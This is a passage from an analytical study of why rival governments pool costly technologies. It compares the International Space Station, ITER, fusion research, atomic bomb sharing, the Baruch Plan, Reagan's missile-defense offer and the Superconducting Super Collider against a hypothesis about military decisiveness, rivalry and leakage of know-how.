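Congress was less patient. In July 1998 the United States imposed sanctions on seven Russian organizations, including Glavkosmos, that it suspected of helping Iran's missile program. Early in 2000 both houses unanimously passed the Iran Nonproliferation Act, and Clinton signed it in March. The act required the president to report anyone who supplied Iran with technology for missiles or for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and allowed him to punish them.

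A separate section, on the station, barred the US government from making "extraordinary payments" to the Russian Space Agency or the companies under it. These were payments for station work that Russia had promised to do at its own expense, or for any human spaceflight work not already under contract at the start of 1999. To lift the ban, the president had to certify that Russia was working to stop dangerous exports to Iran, and that neither the agency nor its companies had made any in the past year. Payments were still allowed in emergencies that threatened the crew's lives.

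In 1993 the United States had offered station money as a reward for obeying export rules, and now Congress was withholding it as a penalty. This punished the part of Russian industry that the workshop, meeting later that year, considered the best behaved. One participant warned that punishing station companies for what other Russian firms did would backfire by pushing the station companies toward other customers.

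The ban was also hard to keep. Russia had agreed to provide Soyuz lifeboats for the whole crew only until 2006, and the loss of Columbia had shown how much NASA depended on them. By then, refusing to pay Russia would have hurt the American program at least as much as the Russian one. The George W. Bush administration asked Congress for an exception, and in 2005 Congress let NASA buy seats and services from Russia.

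### Military value as a reason to cooperate

The merger doesn't refute the strong form of the decisiveness hypothesis, because the two countries combined their plans for space stations, which had lost their military role at least 15 years earlier. They used their rockets for the joint project but didn't design or build rockets together.

Still, D explains very little of what happened. It was equally low for crewed stations in 1978, when Carter's administration abandoned the docking talks, and in 1991, when Bush's refused a docking. The Soviet collapse was the decisive event. It lowered r far more than any change in the technology had lowered D. It also left Russia unable to pay for Mir-2, which increased what both countries could save by working together (S), and it created the fear of missile sales that increased N. Because all three changed within about two years, we can't tell from the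 history how much each contributed.

The hypothesis also treats military value purely as an obstacle, and in this case it was partly a motive. The inequality can accommodate this, because the benefit of keeping Russian engineers and companies away from other customers is part of N:

benefit = fall in the chance of a dangerous sale × damage the sale would do

Preventing a sale brings a bigger benefit when the technology would be more decisive in a third country's hands. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile government's purchase of long-range missile technology would cost the United States $100 billion. The $400 million paid to Russia would then be worth spending if it lowered the chance of such a sale by only 0.4 percentage points, even if the shuttle flights to Mir had been useless.

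This reasoning applies only in unusual conditions. Russia already had excellent missiles, so the United States had little to lose by helping to employ the people who made them. The danger was mainly that their know-how would spread to countries that didn't yet have it. If Russia had been behind in rocketry and hoping to catch up through the joint station, the military value of that know-how would have been a strong reason to keep Russia out.

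The merger also counts against Grieco's claim that states in decline are warier of a partner's gains. Russia was declining faster than almost any great power had in peacetime, yet its government accepted American leadership of the station and gave up a valuable contract to join. Khasbulatov and his allies reacted much as Grieco would have predicted, but they lost. Yeltsin's government probably had to choose between a junior role in a shared station and no new station.

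## How the agreements limit what partners learn and control

The joint station put Russian and American engineers side by side for decades, which Richard Perle had warned against when the proposal was a fusion reactor. The governments addressed this concern mostly by dividing the work so that each partner builds whole pieces, delivers them finished, and tells the others what they need to know to connect and operate them safely. ITER's members divided their reactor in a similar way, though they share much more of what they learn from it. In both projects, this division of work lowers the leakage (t) of militarily useful know-how.

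### Who owns and runs the station

Fifteen governments signed the station's founding treaty in Washington on 29 January 1998. *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998), published in Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty series, gives the English text. Each partner owns the modules it provides, registers them as its own space objects, and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its citizens aboard. Patent law treats an invention as made in the country that registered the module, so something an American invents in Russia's Zvezda module counts as invented in Russia.

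The United States has the lead role, which covers overall management, safety requirements and making the pieces work together. NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998), its agreement with the Russian Space Agency, limits this authority. A board of all five agencies, chaired by NASA, coordinates the station's operation and is supposed to decide by consensus. If the agencies can't agree in time, the chair may decide alone, except on mainly political questions. But a partner that disputes the decision need not apply it to its own modules while the governments consult. NASA can therefore settle an argument about the supply schedule but can't force a change to Russia's Zvezda module.

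Russia got better terms than the partners in Freedom had. Under the 1988 treaty, in Tractatenblad's *Agreement on Cooperation in the Detailed Design, Development, Operation, and Utilization* (1989), Europe, Japan and Canada added elements to a "core U.S. Space Station". In the 1998 text, American and Russian elements together form the foundation. The American Institute of Physics reported that the joint plan of November 1993 put all command under Houston and gave the Russian control center only a backup role. Under the terms negotiated by 1998, Moscow would share in commanding the whole station.

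### Research time and barter

Partners earn research time by supplying hardware. Europe and Japan give up 49 percent of their laboratories in exchange for power and other services from American and Canadian equipment. Russia planned to supply most of these services for itself, so it gives up no laboratory space and has no claim on anyone else's. The table shows the shares in NASA's memorandum.

| Partner | Use of its own laboratories | Use of other laboratories | Share of non-Russian power and crew time |
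|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.7% | 46.7% of Europe's and Japan's | 76.6% |
| Japan | 51% | None | 12.8% |
| Europe | 51% | None | 8.3% |
| Canada | Has none | 2.3% of the American, European and Japanese | 2.3% |
| Russia | 100% | None | None, but it keeps its own |

With a crew of seven, Russia has the right to the working time of three people, and the other partners share that of the remaining four. NASA gets 76.6 percent of the shared time, equal to about 3.1 people, so although it leads the project, it gets only about as much labor as Russia before time for maintenance is deducted. A research plan that stays within a partner's allocation and doesn't interfere with anyone else's normally gets automatic approval, so Russian scientists don't have to persuade NASA that an experiment is worthwhile or explain much about it.

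The treaty also commits the partners to minimize payments to one another, partly through barter. The European Space Agency, for example, had Italian industry build two of the three connecting nodes in the American segment, and in return the shuttle carried Columbus into orbit. In a smaller trade, it gave NASA research equipment in exchange for early use of the station. Governments like barter because each spends its money at home. Barter also limits the leakage of know-how, since the recipient gets a finished object without the means of making another.

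Barter works only if each partner can afford to build its part, and Russia often couldn't. Jamestown's *Space* (1998), a news brief from an American research institute, reported that NASA would pay the Russian space agency $60 million for research time, if Congress agreed, so that Russia could finish its components. According to the brief, this would essentially make the agency NASA's subcontractor instead of its partner.

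### What the partners must tell each other

Article 19 of the 1998 treaty most directly limits what partners learn about each other's technology. But partners normally exchange data on interfaces, integration and safety without restrictions. For example, an American engineer connecting equipment to a Russian module has to know how much force the docking ring can take and what voltage the sockets supply.

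The rules are stricter for detailed design data, manufacturing methods and related software. A partner hands these over only if both sides consider them necessary, so the owner effectively has a veto. The owner can also mark them as export-controlled or proprietary, and the recipient may use marked data only as the notice allows. A notice can limit use to the station and forbid giving copies to anyone else without written permission. Partners transfer classified data only if both governments agree. No partner has to break its own export laws, and the duty to protect data continues after a partner withdraws. The Parliament of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) bars people in Canada from knowingly passing on such confidential information without the provider's consent, with a few exceptions such as public safety.

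Rockets stay largely outside the shared system. Each partner flies its own and is responsible for them until they enter a control zone around the station. NASA needs to know when a Russian cargo ship will arrive and how it will approach, but not how the launcher's engines work. The partners therefore have the least reason to discuss rockets, the technology with the highest military decisiveness (D).

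These rules control documents better than they control what people learn. The memorandum provides for joint technical reviews, jointly signed specifications, liaison staff in Houston and Moscow, and crew training in both countries. An engineer who attends reviews for years learns how the other side tests equipment and traces faults, and nobody can mark that knowledge as restricted. Perle's objection applied here too, but by the 1990s few people in Washington shared it.

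### How "peaceful purposes" came to allow military research

The station is a civil one "for peaceful purposes", but each partner decides what counts as peaceful in the modules it provides. This rule arose from a dispute between the United States and its allies over Space Station Freedom.

NASA and the State Department had played down military uses when they invited other countries to join, and Defense Department witnesses had told Congress that they had no interest in the station. Late in 1986 the Defense Department changed its mind. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Use Space Station for ‘Star Wars’* reported that the department might want to do missile defense research on the station, and that the next round of talks would wait until Washington had a position that denied the partners a veto. In April 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to Secretary of State George Shultz that the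 United States should be ready to build the station alone if "the price of cooperation is too high". He was referring to a ban on military activities or an equal say for the partners, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The partners were planning to contribute about $3.8 billion.

Both sides could sign because the partner that provided a module decided whether a use of it was peaceful. American policy already held that peaceful purposes "allow for activities in pursuit of national security goals", according to SpaceNews' *National Space Policy*. The Pentagon could therefore use the American laboratory, while Europe could keep military work out of its Columbus module even though NASA had a right to nearly half of it. A partner could not use the clause to deny anyone shared resources such as power.

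The governments kept this rule when Russia joined, so each former rival may do military research a few meters from the other's crew. The clause gives almost no protection against a rival. It probably caused little trouble in the 1990s because neither side's armed forces still had much use for a crewed station.

### Power from one side, propulsion from the other

The thin air at the station's altitude slows it down, so it gradually sinks and needs regular pushes back up. Russia is mainly responsible for these, using the engines of Zvezda and of docked Progress cargo ships, which also bring the propellant. The United States supplies most of the electricity from solar panels on the truss.

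Controlling the station's orientation takes both American and Russian equipment. Four heavy spinning wheels in the American segment hold the station steady without propellant by absorbing the forces that would turn it. When the wheels reach their limit, Russian thrusters fire to hold the station steady while the wheels reset.

Budget cuts produced much of the mutual dependence. The planners of 1998 didn't intend Russia to rely so heavily on American power. Their memorandum called for a Russian power platform averaging 19 kilowatts, compared with NASA's 75, and a Russian module with its own spinning wheels. Russia never launched the power platform, mostly for lack of money. NASA was preparing a propulsion module in case Zvezda never arrived, but didn't launch it once Zvezda was working.

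That dependence holds the partners together more firmly than the treaty does. Any country can withdraw on a year's notice. If Canada leaves, it must ensure the United States can keep using Canadian equipment, in return for compensation, but no other partner, including Russia, has such a duty. Leaving is legally easy but physically very hard, which became important after 2022.

### Zarya, from Moscow to orbit

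A partner can own a module without learning how it was made, as happened with Zarya, the station's first module. Zarya counts as an American element because NASA paid roughly $200 million for it, but the Khrunichev factory in Moscow designed and built it under a contract with Boeing. At this stage the Americans learned what they needed to check that the module was safe and would fit, and as the paying customer they probably saw more of it than of Zvezda. Khrunichev kept its production methods to itself and learned how an American customer wants its hardware tested and documented.

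Russian teams then took Zarya to Baikonur and launched it on a Proton in November 1998. For this step, NASA needed to know the orbit and the launch stresses. Two weeks later, a shuttle crew used the shuttle's robotic arm to join Zarya to Unity, the first American-built module. The adapter between them had a Russian docking mechanism descended from the Apollo–Soyuz one. From then on, both control centers could monitor Zarya's behavior and faults, but Russia ran and maintained it. Although the United States owned Zarya, it could not have built a second one without going back to Khrunichev.

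### ITER's common owner and separate suppliers

ITER has no lead country. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) created a single body to build and run the reactor, with its own legal personality and a staff who may not take instructions from any government. The seven members control it through a Council. They must be unanimous on the most important matters, including the total budget, the cost shares, the choice of director-general and the admission of new members. On most other questions they try for consensus and, if that fails, take a vote weighted by contribution. Safety and licensing decisions also need the consent of the European Union as host.

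Europe covers about 45 percent of ITER's construction costs and each other member about 9 percent, which gives Europe the largest vote but less than half of the total. For the operating phase, the members agreed on a more even split, with 34 percent for Europe, 13 percent each for the United States and Japan, and 10 percent each for the rest.

Members make most of their construction contributions in kind. Each has set up a Domestic Agency, which orders components from companies, usually domestic ones, to the central organization's specifications. A member gets a fixed credit for each component, whatever it ends up costing. The seven governments therefore don't have to compare prices in Chinese, Russian and American factories, but nobody knows exactly what ITER costs.

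ITER's rules on know-how are much more open than the station's. A member that invents something while working on ITER owns the invention but must license it to the others, free of charge for publicly funded fusion research and on equal terms for commercial fusion. Trade secrets that a company already had remain its own, but the central organization gets, in confidence, what it needs to run and repair the machine. Other members can ask for a paid license or ask to buy the same part, and the supplier's government must use its best efforts to arrange one or the other.

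We would expect this contrast under the decisiveness hypothesis, because rocketry still mattered for war in 1998 and tokamaks did not in 2006. But ITER exists to produce knowledge about fusion, whereas the station's partners mainly wanted a place to work, so the two projects' agreements would probably have differed even if rockets had had no military use.

Article 20 of the ITER agreement is stricter than the station's clause on peaceful purposes. Members may use technology they receive or develop under the agreement only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass it to anyone else for nuclear weapons or other military uses. Technology they develop independently is exempt, and national export controls still apply. According to Degitz, the Council's working group on these matters was later chaired by Michael Roberts, the American official who had doubted that a joint reactor would ever happen.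 The article provides for consultation but not inspections, so it would do little to stop a member determined to cheat. Members could accept this weakness because little of the technology in a tokamak would be worth misusing.

Leaving ITER is much more expensive than leaving the station. No member could give notice of withdrawal until October 2017, ten years after the agreement took effect, and the host can't leave at all. A member that withdraws still owes its entire contribution to construction, and if it leaves once the reactor is operating, it also owes its share of decommissioning. The other members keep their licenses to the departing member's inventions. The United States had left the project in 1998, which probably showed the negotiators why they needed such terms.

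### A piece of the vacuum vessel

The chamber that will hold ITER's plasma is a double-walled steel ring made of nine sectors, each weighing about 440 tonnes. South Korea took on four of them and Europe five. Hyundai Heavy Industries built the first in Ulsan to the central organization's design. It has shielding blocks from India between its walls and a port from Russia at the top. The sector reached France in August 2020. Workers there fitted it with thermal shields and two large magnet coils, and in May 2022 they lowered the assembly into the reactor pit.

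The central organization learned the most about the sector as a whole, because French law makes it responsible for nuclear safety, so it needs the inspection records. Hyundai learned how to weld very thick steel into a complicated shape with errors of only a few millimeters. If it invented a welding method along the way, laboratories in all seven members could use that method for fusion but would have no right to use it on submarine hulls. A license doesn't transfer a welding team's skill, so the European firms making the other five sectors had to develop much of it themselves.

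### What the division of work costs

The drawback of these limits is easiest to see in the station's duplicated equipment, which includes two main control centers, two kinds of spacesuit and two electrical systems at different voltages, with converters between them. Some of this duplication has been useful, most obviously when Russian spacecraft kept the station going after the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Divided control is riskier. In July 2021 the thrusters of Nauka, a newly docked Russian module, began firing by mistake and turned the station through about one and a half rotations. Controllers in Houston could not switch them off, and those in Moscow could send commands to the module only when it passed over Russian ground stations. Controllers used other Russian thrusters to counter Nauka's until they stopped.

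ITER's price shows up in its schedule and budget. The costs below are rough, mix prices from different years and include some inflation.

| Plan | First plasma | Deuterium–tritium operation | Construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | Early 2020s | About €5 billion |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | About €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | About €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | About €25 billion |

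In 2018 the US Energy Department extrapolated from its own expenses to estimate ITER's cost at $65 billion, a figure that ITER rejected. The 2024 plan delayed the most important fusion experiments by four years and first plasma by nine. First plasma slipped further because the 2025 plasma was to be a brief test of an unfinished machine, whereas ITER now plans to install much more equipment before starting.

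Some of the delay came from how the members had divided authority. When a design change made a component more expensive, the member supplying it got no extra credit, so it had good reason to resist. The director-general could not overrule the Domestic Agencies, and there was no common reserve to compensate them. The agreement requires an outside review of management every two years. William Madia, a former director of an American laboratory, led the review for 2013, which was scathing. When Bernard Bigot took over as director-general in 2015, he insisted on the power to make binding technical decisions and on a reserve fund to pay for changes.

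Dividing the manufacturing caused other problems. Six of the seven members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, which meant setting up and testing production in six places. The edges of the first vacuum vessel sectors didn't match the design closely enough for automatic welding to the sectors beside them, the kind of fault to expect when separate factories make parts that must fit exactly. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator withheld permission to weld the sectors together. Inspectors also found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, though these could have happened in a purely national project. In July 2023 workers lifted the first assembly back out of the pit for repair.

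National projects of this kind also run late and over budget. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser for inertial fusion, had one government and one laboratory in charge, yet it cost about three times the original estimate and took seven years longer than planned. ITER's cost rose roughly fivefold, but having seven owners doesn't explain all of that increase. Much of the duplication was also deliberate. One factory could have made all nine vessel sectors more cheaply, but then only one member would have learned how. Most members joined partly to prepare their industries to build their own reactors.

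The ITER agreement came into force in October 2007 for 35 years, with the last five set aside for shutting the reactor down. Shutdown would therefore begin in 2037, but delays have pushed the first deuterium–tritium experiments to 2039. The Council can extend the agreement by up to ten years if all seven members agree by October 2036.

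## Cases that separate the technology from the rivalry

The rivalry between Washington and Moscow faded in the same years that fusion reactors and space stations became too expensive for one country. The histories of ITER and the space station therefore can't show whether military decisiveness (D), rivalry (r) or cost mattered most. Other cases come closer to changing one factor at a time, either because the same two governments dealt with two technologies at once or because one government dealt with both an ally and a rival over the same technology.

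### Two kinds of fusion

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union were working on both magnetic and inertial fusion, so the rivalry was the same for each, but inertial fusion was much closer to a weapon. A hydrogen bomb is an inertial fusion device in which an atomic bomb supplies the energy that crushes the fuel. American weapons designers used laser experiments to check their computer models. They also hoped that a more powerful machine would let them simulate the effects of nuclear explosions if a treaty banned underground tests. The Energy Department paid for most of this research from its weapons budget and kept much of it secret, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

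If D held rivals back, they should have shared magnetic fusion and kept inertial fusion to themselves, and they did. Their exchanges on magnetic fusion peaked in 1976. That year Leonid Rudakov, a physicist from Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, gave talks at American laboratories about crushing a fuel pellet with X-rays from an electron beam. The principle was close to that of a hydrogen bomb, and American officials told the scientists who heard him to treat what he said as secret. A decade later the American and Soviet governments were designing ITER together, while American security rules still restricted foreign collaboration on inertial fusion.

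Secrecy also varied within inertial fusion according to how useful the work was for weapons. Livermore, a weapons laboratory, did both secret and open research with its laser. The University of Rochester used an approach less relevant to bombs, and all its work was open. Heavy-ion beams had no military purpose, and the Energy Department ran its small program on them from the same office as magnetic fusion.

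However, inertial fusion also needed foreign money less. In 1984 the United States spent $170 million on it and $471 million on magnetic fusion. Federal spending on military research roughly doubled between 1982 and the budget request for 1988, while spending on energy research fell by more than 40 percent. Other countries' inertial programs were also much smaller than their magnetic ones, so those countries had less to contribute.

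The 1990s provide fairly good evidence that D mattered in its own right, apart from cost. The next big American laser, the National Ignition Facility, would cost more than $1 billion, and relations with Russia were better than they had been for decades. The United States turned to France and Britain, both nuclear-armed allies, for help with the technology and cost. It did not bring in Russia, even though the two countries were then merging their space stations. Los Alamos and the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov did begin unclassified experiments together in 1993, on very strong magnetic fields, but neither country put its pellet research into a joint project.

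### One bomb, an ally and a rival

The atomic bomb is a case where the potential partner varied while the technology stayed the same. No technology had a higher decisiveness (D) in 1943, so if decisiveness alone prevented pooling, no two states would have shared the bomb.

Britain and the United States agreed to share their work on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. British scientists concluded in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was practical. President Franklin Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that autumn, but the British government thought it was ahead and was slow to answer. By the end of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British and were telling them less. Winston Churchill pressed for months to restore the exchange, and on 19 August 1943 he and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone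 else, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent. Churchill also let the president decide what commercial use Britain could make of atomic energy after the war.

The British project largely merged into the American one, and about two dozen scientists from Britain moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The US Army ran nearly everything, but the arrangement still counts as pooling because Britain supplied staff and had a veto over the bomb's use.

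In the inequality's terms, r was close to zero and the benefit was enormous, since both governments believed they were racing Germany. Leakage (t) was very high, and spies gave the design to Moscow. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had come to Los Alamos with the British team. A state that pools work with a trustworthy ally is also exposed to that ally's security failures, so it has to consider the intentions of everyone who might get the know-how.

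The sharing ended in peacetime. On 1 August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It stopped American officials from passing atomic secrets to any other country, including Britain. D was as high as ever, and nobody in Washington expected a British attack. But the war was over and the United States had working factories and bombs, so it no longer needed British help. Spies were also in the news after British police arrested the physicist Alan Nunn May that March for passing secrets to Moscow. The act may also have passed partly because Roosevelt and Churchill had never told Congress about the Quebec Agreement. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such act if he had seen the agreement.

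In June 1946, while Congress was debating the McMahon Act, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. Under this plan, the United States and its rival, the Soviet Union, would have pooled the most decisive technology of the time. The plan failed, as the hypothesis predicts.

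The two sides disagreed about who should give up what first. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the new authority was working, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted everyone to destroy their bombs before agreeing on controls. Under either sequence, one side would have had only the other's promise to protect it during the transition. This is the situation Powell describes in his argument about rivals who can't commit themselves. The commission approved the American plan that December by 10 votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was useless without Soviet participation.

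Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Those that discuss the Baruch Plan tend to treat it as a warning, and they blame its failure on secrecy, American domestic politics, growing tension between the superpowers and worries about sovereignty. In one of these works, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. That treaty didn't pool anything, but it fits the earlier point about saturation, that two leading powers may work together mainly to keep everyone else out.

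The comparison between 1943 and 1946 is imperfect because the end of the war changed both what the United States could gain and whom it was dealing with. A better comparison is 1958, when the United States resumed sharing nuclear weapons designs with Britain while keeping them from a rival. The bomb was still decisive then. Britain had already built its own hydrogen bomb, so it also had less to learn.

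### Reagan's offer to share missile defenses

Forty years after the Baruch Plan, another American president, Ronald Reagan, offered to give Moscow a potentially decisive technology, a defense against missiles. He did so even though a working defense might have let one superpower attack the other without fear of retaliation, which by Powell's logic made it among the most dangerous things a rival could have.

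He explained how at a White House meeting on 6 June 1986, according to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's account, published as the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. If the Strategic Defense Initiative produced a working system, Reagan would invite Soviet observers to the tests and tell them that the United States would deploy it only once both sides had eliminated their nuclear weapons. He would then make the system available to the Soviet Union and everyone else, as insurance against a third country building a bomb. Reagan acknowledged that the program aroused deep mistrust in Moscow, but he refused to bargain it away.

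At the Reykjavik summit that October, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the idea seriously, since the Americans wouldn't even share milking machines. The two governments also agreed there to bring Japan and Euratom into their joint fusion project. In a single weekend, the same leaders accepted cooperation on fusion, which has a low D, and rejected it on a technology with a high D.

Another difference was that the fusion partners were considering a cheap design study, whereas Reagan was promising a finished system that nobody knew how to build. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, had pointed out in June that it couldn't be ready before Reagan left office, so a later president would have had to keep the promise.

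Leakage can't explain the refusal, because it came from the side that stood to receive the technology. Gorbachev would have had to give up his missiles relying on an American promise, and if the promise failed he would have had no defense and no deterrent. The more decisive a technology is, the more a rival loses by trusting an offer that turns out to be false. So a high D can prevent sharing even when the leader who has the technology sincerely wants to share it.

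### China inside ITER and outside the space station

China and the United States have been partners in ITER since 2003, with equal shares of the construction. Physicists from the two countries have also run joint experiments on each other's tokamaks. Yet China has never taken part in the International Space Station. A Chinese deputy science minister said in 2007 that his country hoped to join, and the head of the European Space Agency later supported the idea, but the United States was unwilling.

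In April 2011 Congress made cooperation even harder by barring NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia and a longtime critic of China's human rights record, added the ban to that year's spending law. Congress has renewed the Wolf Amendment every year since. Later versions allow exceptions if NASA certifies that a project won't transfer sensitive technology or involve officials responsible for human rights abuses.

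Crewed stations had lost their military role long before, so China could have joined if only the station's own D had mattered. But the rockets and guidance systems behind a station still had military value, and China had much more to learn about them than Russia did. Congress had worried since the late 1990s that American satellite companies were helping China improve its missiles. In January 2007 China also destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, which showed that it could attack American ones. The shared machine therefore needs a low D, and the technologies a partner would learn about by working on it must also be fairly harmless in that partner's hands.

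Three other differences weaken the comparison between the station and ITER:

- **Money:** By 2011 the station was nearly complete, so a new partner would have saved the United States little, whereas ITER was just beginning to get expensive.
- **Control:** The station's partners couldn't admit China without American consent. ITER had no lead country, and the United States was itself rejoining when China came in.
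- **Congress:** Wolf chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA and the White House science office. A different subcommittee funds the Energy Department, which pays for ITER, so magnetic fusion may have escaped his clause partly because of how Congress divides up the budget.

China built its own station, Tiangong, launching the core module in April 2021 and adding two laboratories in 2022. The station weighs almost 70 tonnes, about a sixth as much as the ISS. In 1992, before the Wolf Amendment, the Chinese government had already approved a program that was to end with a station, so the amendment wasn't the reason China built one. But exclusion removed any chance that China would settle for a share in someone else's station, as Russia had.

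### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider had no military use, and the foreign partners Washington hoped for were mostly allies. It was to be a proton accelerator in an 87-kilometer ring-shaped tunnel near Waxahachie, Texas, meant mainly to discover what gives elementary particles their mass. The project needed foreign partners for their money. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *International Partnerships in Large Science Projects* (1995), the collider's estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion. At its peak, it would have needed almost $1 billion a year on top of the $600 million the United States was already spending on particle physics.

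With D and r both close to zero, the hypothesis doesn't explain why other countries stayed away. The United States counted on about $2 billion from them and didn't get it. Congress canceled the project in October 1993, after contractors had dug about a quarter of the tunnel and the government had spent about $2 billion.

Part of the problem was that Washington invited partners only after it had chosen the collider's site and made the main engineering decisions. Riordan (2016), a historian of physics, adds that the Reagan administration had launched the project to restore American leadership in particle physics, so any partner would have been a junior one. A European official asked the Office of Technology Assessment why Europe should collaborate to maintain American leadership. Pooling also has to save each partner money. Japan, the main hope for foreign funding, had no plans to build such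 a machine itself, so contributing would have been a new expense, as ITER was for the United States in 1998. European physicists already had plans for a rival collider.

That rival was the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN reused an existing tunnel and obtained commitments from the United States, Russia, China, Japan, India and Canada before giving the machine final approval in 1996. Including labor and in-kind contributions, it cost nearly $10 billion, close to what Congress had refused to pay for the Super Collider. Physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012. Rival countries were thus willing to pay for a collider with no military value, provided they had joined before its final approval.

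The end of the Cold War also hurt the Super Collider. *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan 2000) emphasizes how the Cold War's end changed American priorities for science and the federal deficit. According to the American Physical Society, Congress no longer paid for basic research whose purpose was to compete with the Soviet Union. Weaker rivalry therefore made the project harder to fund, as it may have done for ITER.

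President Bill Clinton decided to support both the Superconducting Super Collider and the space station at one meeting in June 1993. According to the National Security Council, he warned that dropping either would be a loss to science because Congress would spend the savings on something else. A week later the station survived in the House by one vote, with 104 Democrats and 112 Republicans in favor. Congressional aides told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the narrow result made the House much more likely to kill the collider the next day. The House did so by 280 votes to 150, according to FYI's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). The Senate tried to save the project, but in October the House insisted on ending it, by 282 votes to 143, according to FYI's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993).

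### Comparing the cases

The table below includes these cases along with ITER, the space station and the Apollo–Soyuz flight of 1975. The scores are rough judgments made with the outcomes already known. Cost pressure measures how hard it was for the partners to do the work alone. Where the partners shared nothing, the leakage score is a guess at how much a joint project would have given away.

| Case | Decisiveness | Rivalry | Leakage | Cost pressure | Pooled? |
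|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, US and Britain, 1943 | Very high | Very low | High | High, especially for Britain | Yes |
| Atomic bomb, US and Britain, 1946 | Very high | Very low | High | Low for the US | No, sharing ended |
| Baruch Plan, US and Soviet Union, 1946 | Very high | High | High | Low | No |
| Apollo–Soyuz, 1975 | Low, but high for rockets | High | Very low | Low | Yes, for one flight |
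| Inertial fusion, US and Soviet Union, 1980s | High | High | High | Low | No |
| Magnetic fusion, US and Soviet Union, 1985–1990 | Low | High, but falling | Low | High | No, joint design only |
| Missile defense, US and Soviet Union, 1986 | Very high if it worked | High | High | Low | No |
| Super Collider, US and mostly allies, 1993 | None | Very low | None | Very high | No |
| Space station, US and Russia, 1993 | Low, but high for rockets | Low | Low | High | Yes |
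| ITER, seven members, 2006 | Low | Mixed | Low | High | Yes |
| Space station, US and China, 2011 | Low, but high for rockets | High | High | Low | No |

The two rivals that pooled work in 1975 shared very little of military value, and the only partners that pooled work on a decisive technology were close allies. But the Super Collider and the space station had opposite outcomes despite nearly the same scores. The difference was probably the political value of working with Russia, which the table leaves out.

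### Cost, political signals and scientists

Participants most often cited cost as the reason for cooperating. Porro, a journalist who covered a 1987 congressional hearing on fusion, reported officials' warning that the American program needed "an unprecedented degree of collaboration" to meet its goals because the money to go it alone wasn't available. The IAEA also lists sharing the cost of large projects among the reasons for cooperation in fusion. In an interview for the thesis *Science Mega-Project Communities*, Mark Uhran, who had helped run the station program at NASA, spoke of machines whose cost and risk no nation could bear alone.

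Financial pressure explains well why governments looked for partners, but it doesn't reliably predict whether they found any. The Super Collider was under as much pressure as any project in the table. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment listed its cost as $8–11 billion and ITER's as $8–10 billion, but only ITER, which had been a joint project from the start, held its partnership together. Cost also can't explain the choice of partner. At about the same time, the United States turned to France and Britain for help with a laser and to Russia for help with a space station.

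Governments also cooperate to send a political message, and this explains their choice of partner much better than saving money does. Apollo–Soyuz saved almost no money, but it was a very visible demonstration of détente. The space station is the best evidence, because Congress voted on it before and after Russia joined. FYI's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) reports that the later vote was 278 to 155 and credits the agreement with Russia, along with the redesign and lower costs. Even Dick Zimmer, the congressman who had tried to end the program, said the agreement had won it considerably more support in both parties.

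However, the station's margin had already grown from one vote to 24 in a second vote in the summer of 1993, before Russia was a partner, so some of the later increase probably had other causes. Political signaling also can't explain why governments chose magnetic fusion and space stations. A joint laser program would have shown at least as much trust between Reagan and Gorbachev, but it would have meant sharing weapons research. Signaling therefore complements the decisiveness hypothesis more than it contradicts it, since leaders look for a symbol that is impressive and safe to share. Leaders can also signal disapproval by restricting cooperation, as with the Wolf Amendment, which was partly a protest about human rights.

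Scientists' networks seem to have mattered less. They helped fusion a great deal, because Soviet and Western researchers had known each other since the 1950s and one of them, Velikhov, proposed a joint reactor. But Physics Today (1994) points out that individual scientists from hostile countries met and visited each other throughout the Cold War, so these contacts can't explain why governments pooled resources when they did. Particle physicists had perhaps the closest international network of any field. By 1995 researchers from 151 foreign institutions had worked at Fermilab, the main American accelerator laboratory, but the Super Collider still failed to attract enough foreign money. Many American physicists had wanted a national machine because they hoped to make the discoveries themselves. Scientists also contributed little to the space station merger, which was proposed by the heads of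 a Russian agency and a Russian company who wanted to save their programs.

Scientists helped by proposing projects, and cost made governments listen, but neither had much effect on which rivals worked together. That depended more on relations between the governments and on how dangerous the shared know-how was.

### How much of the hypothesis survives

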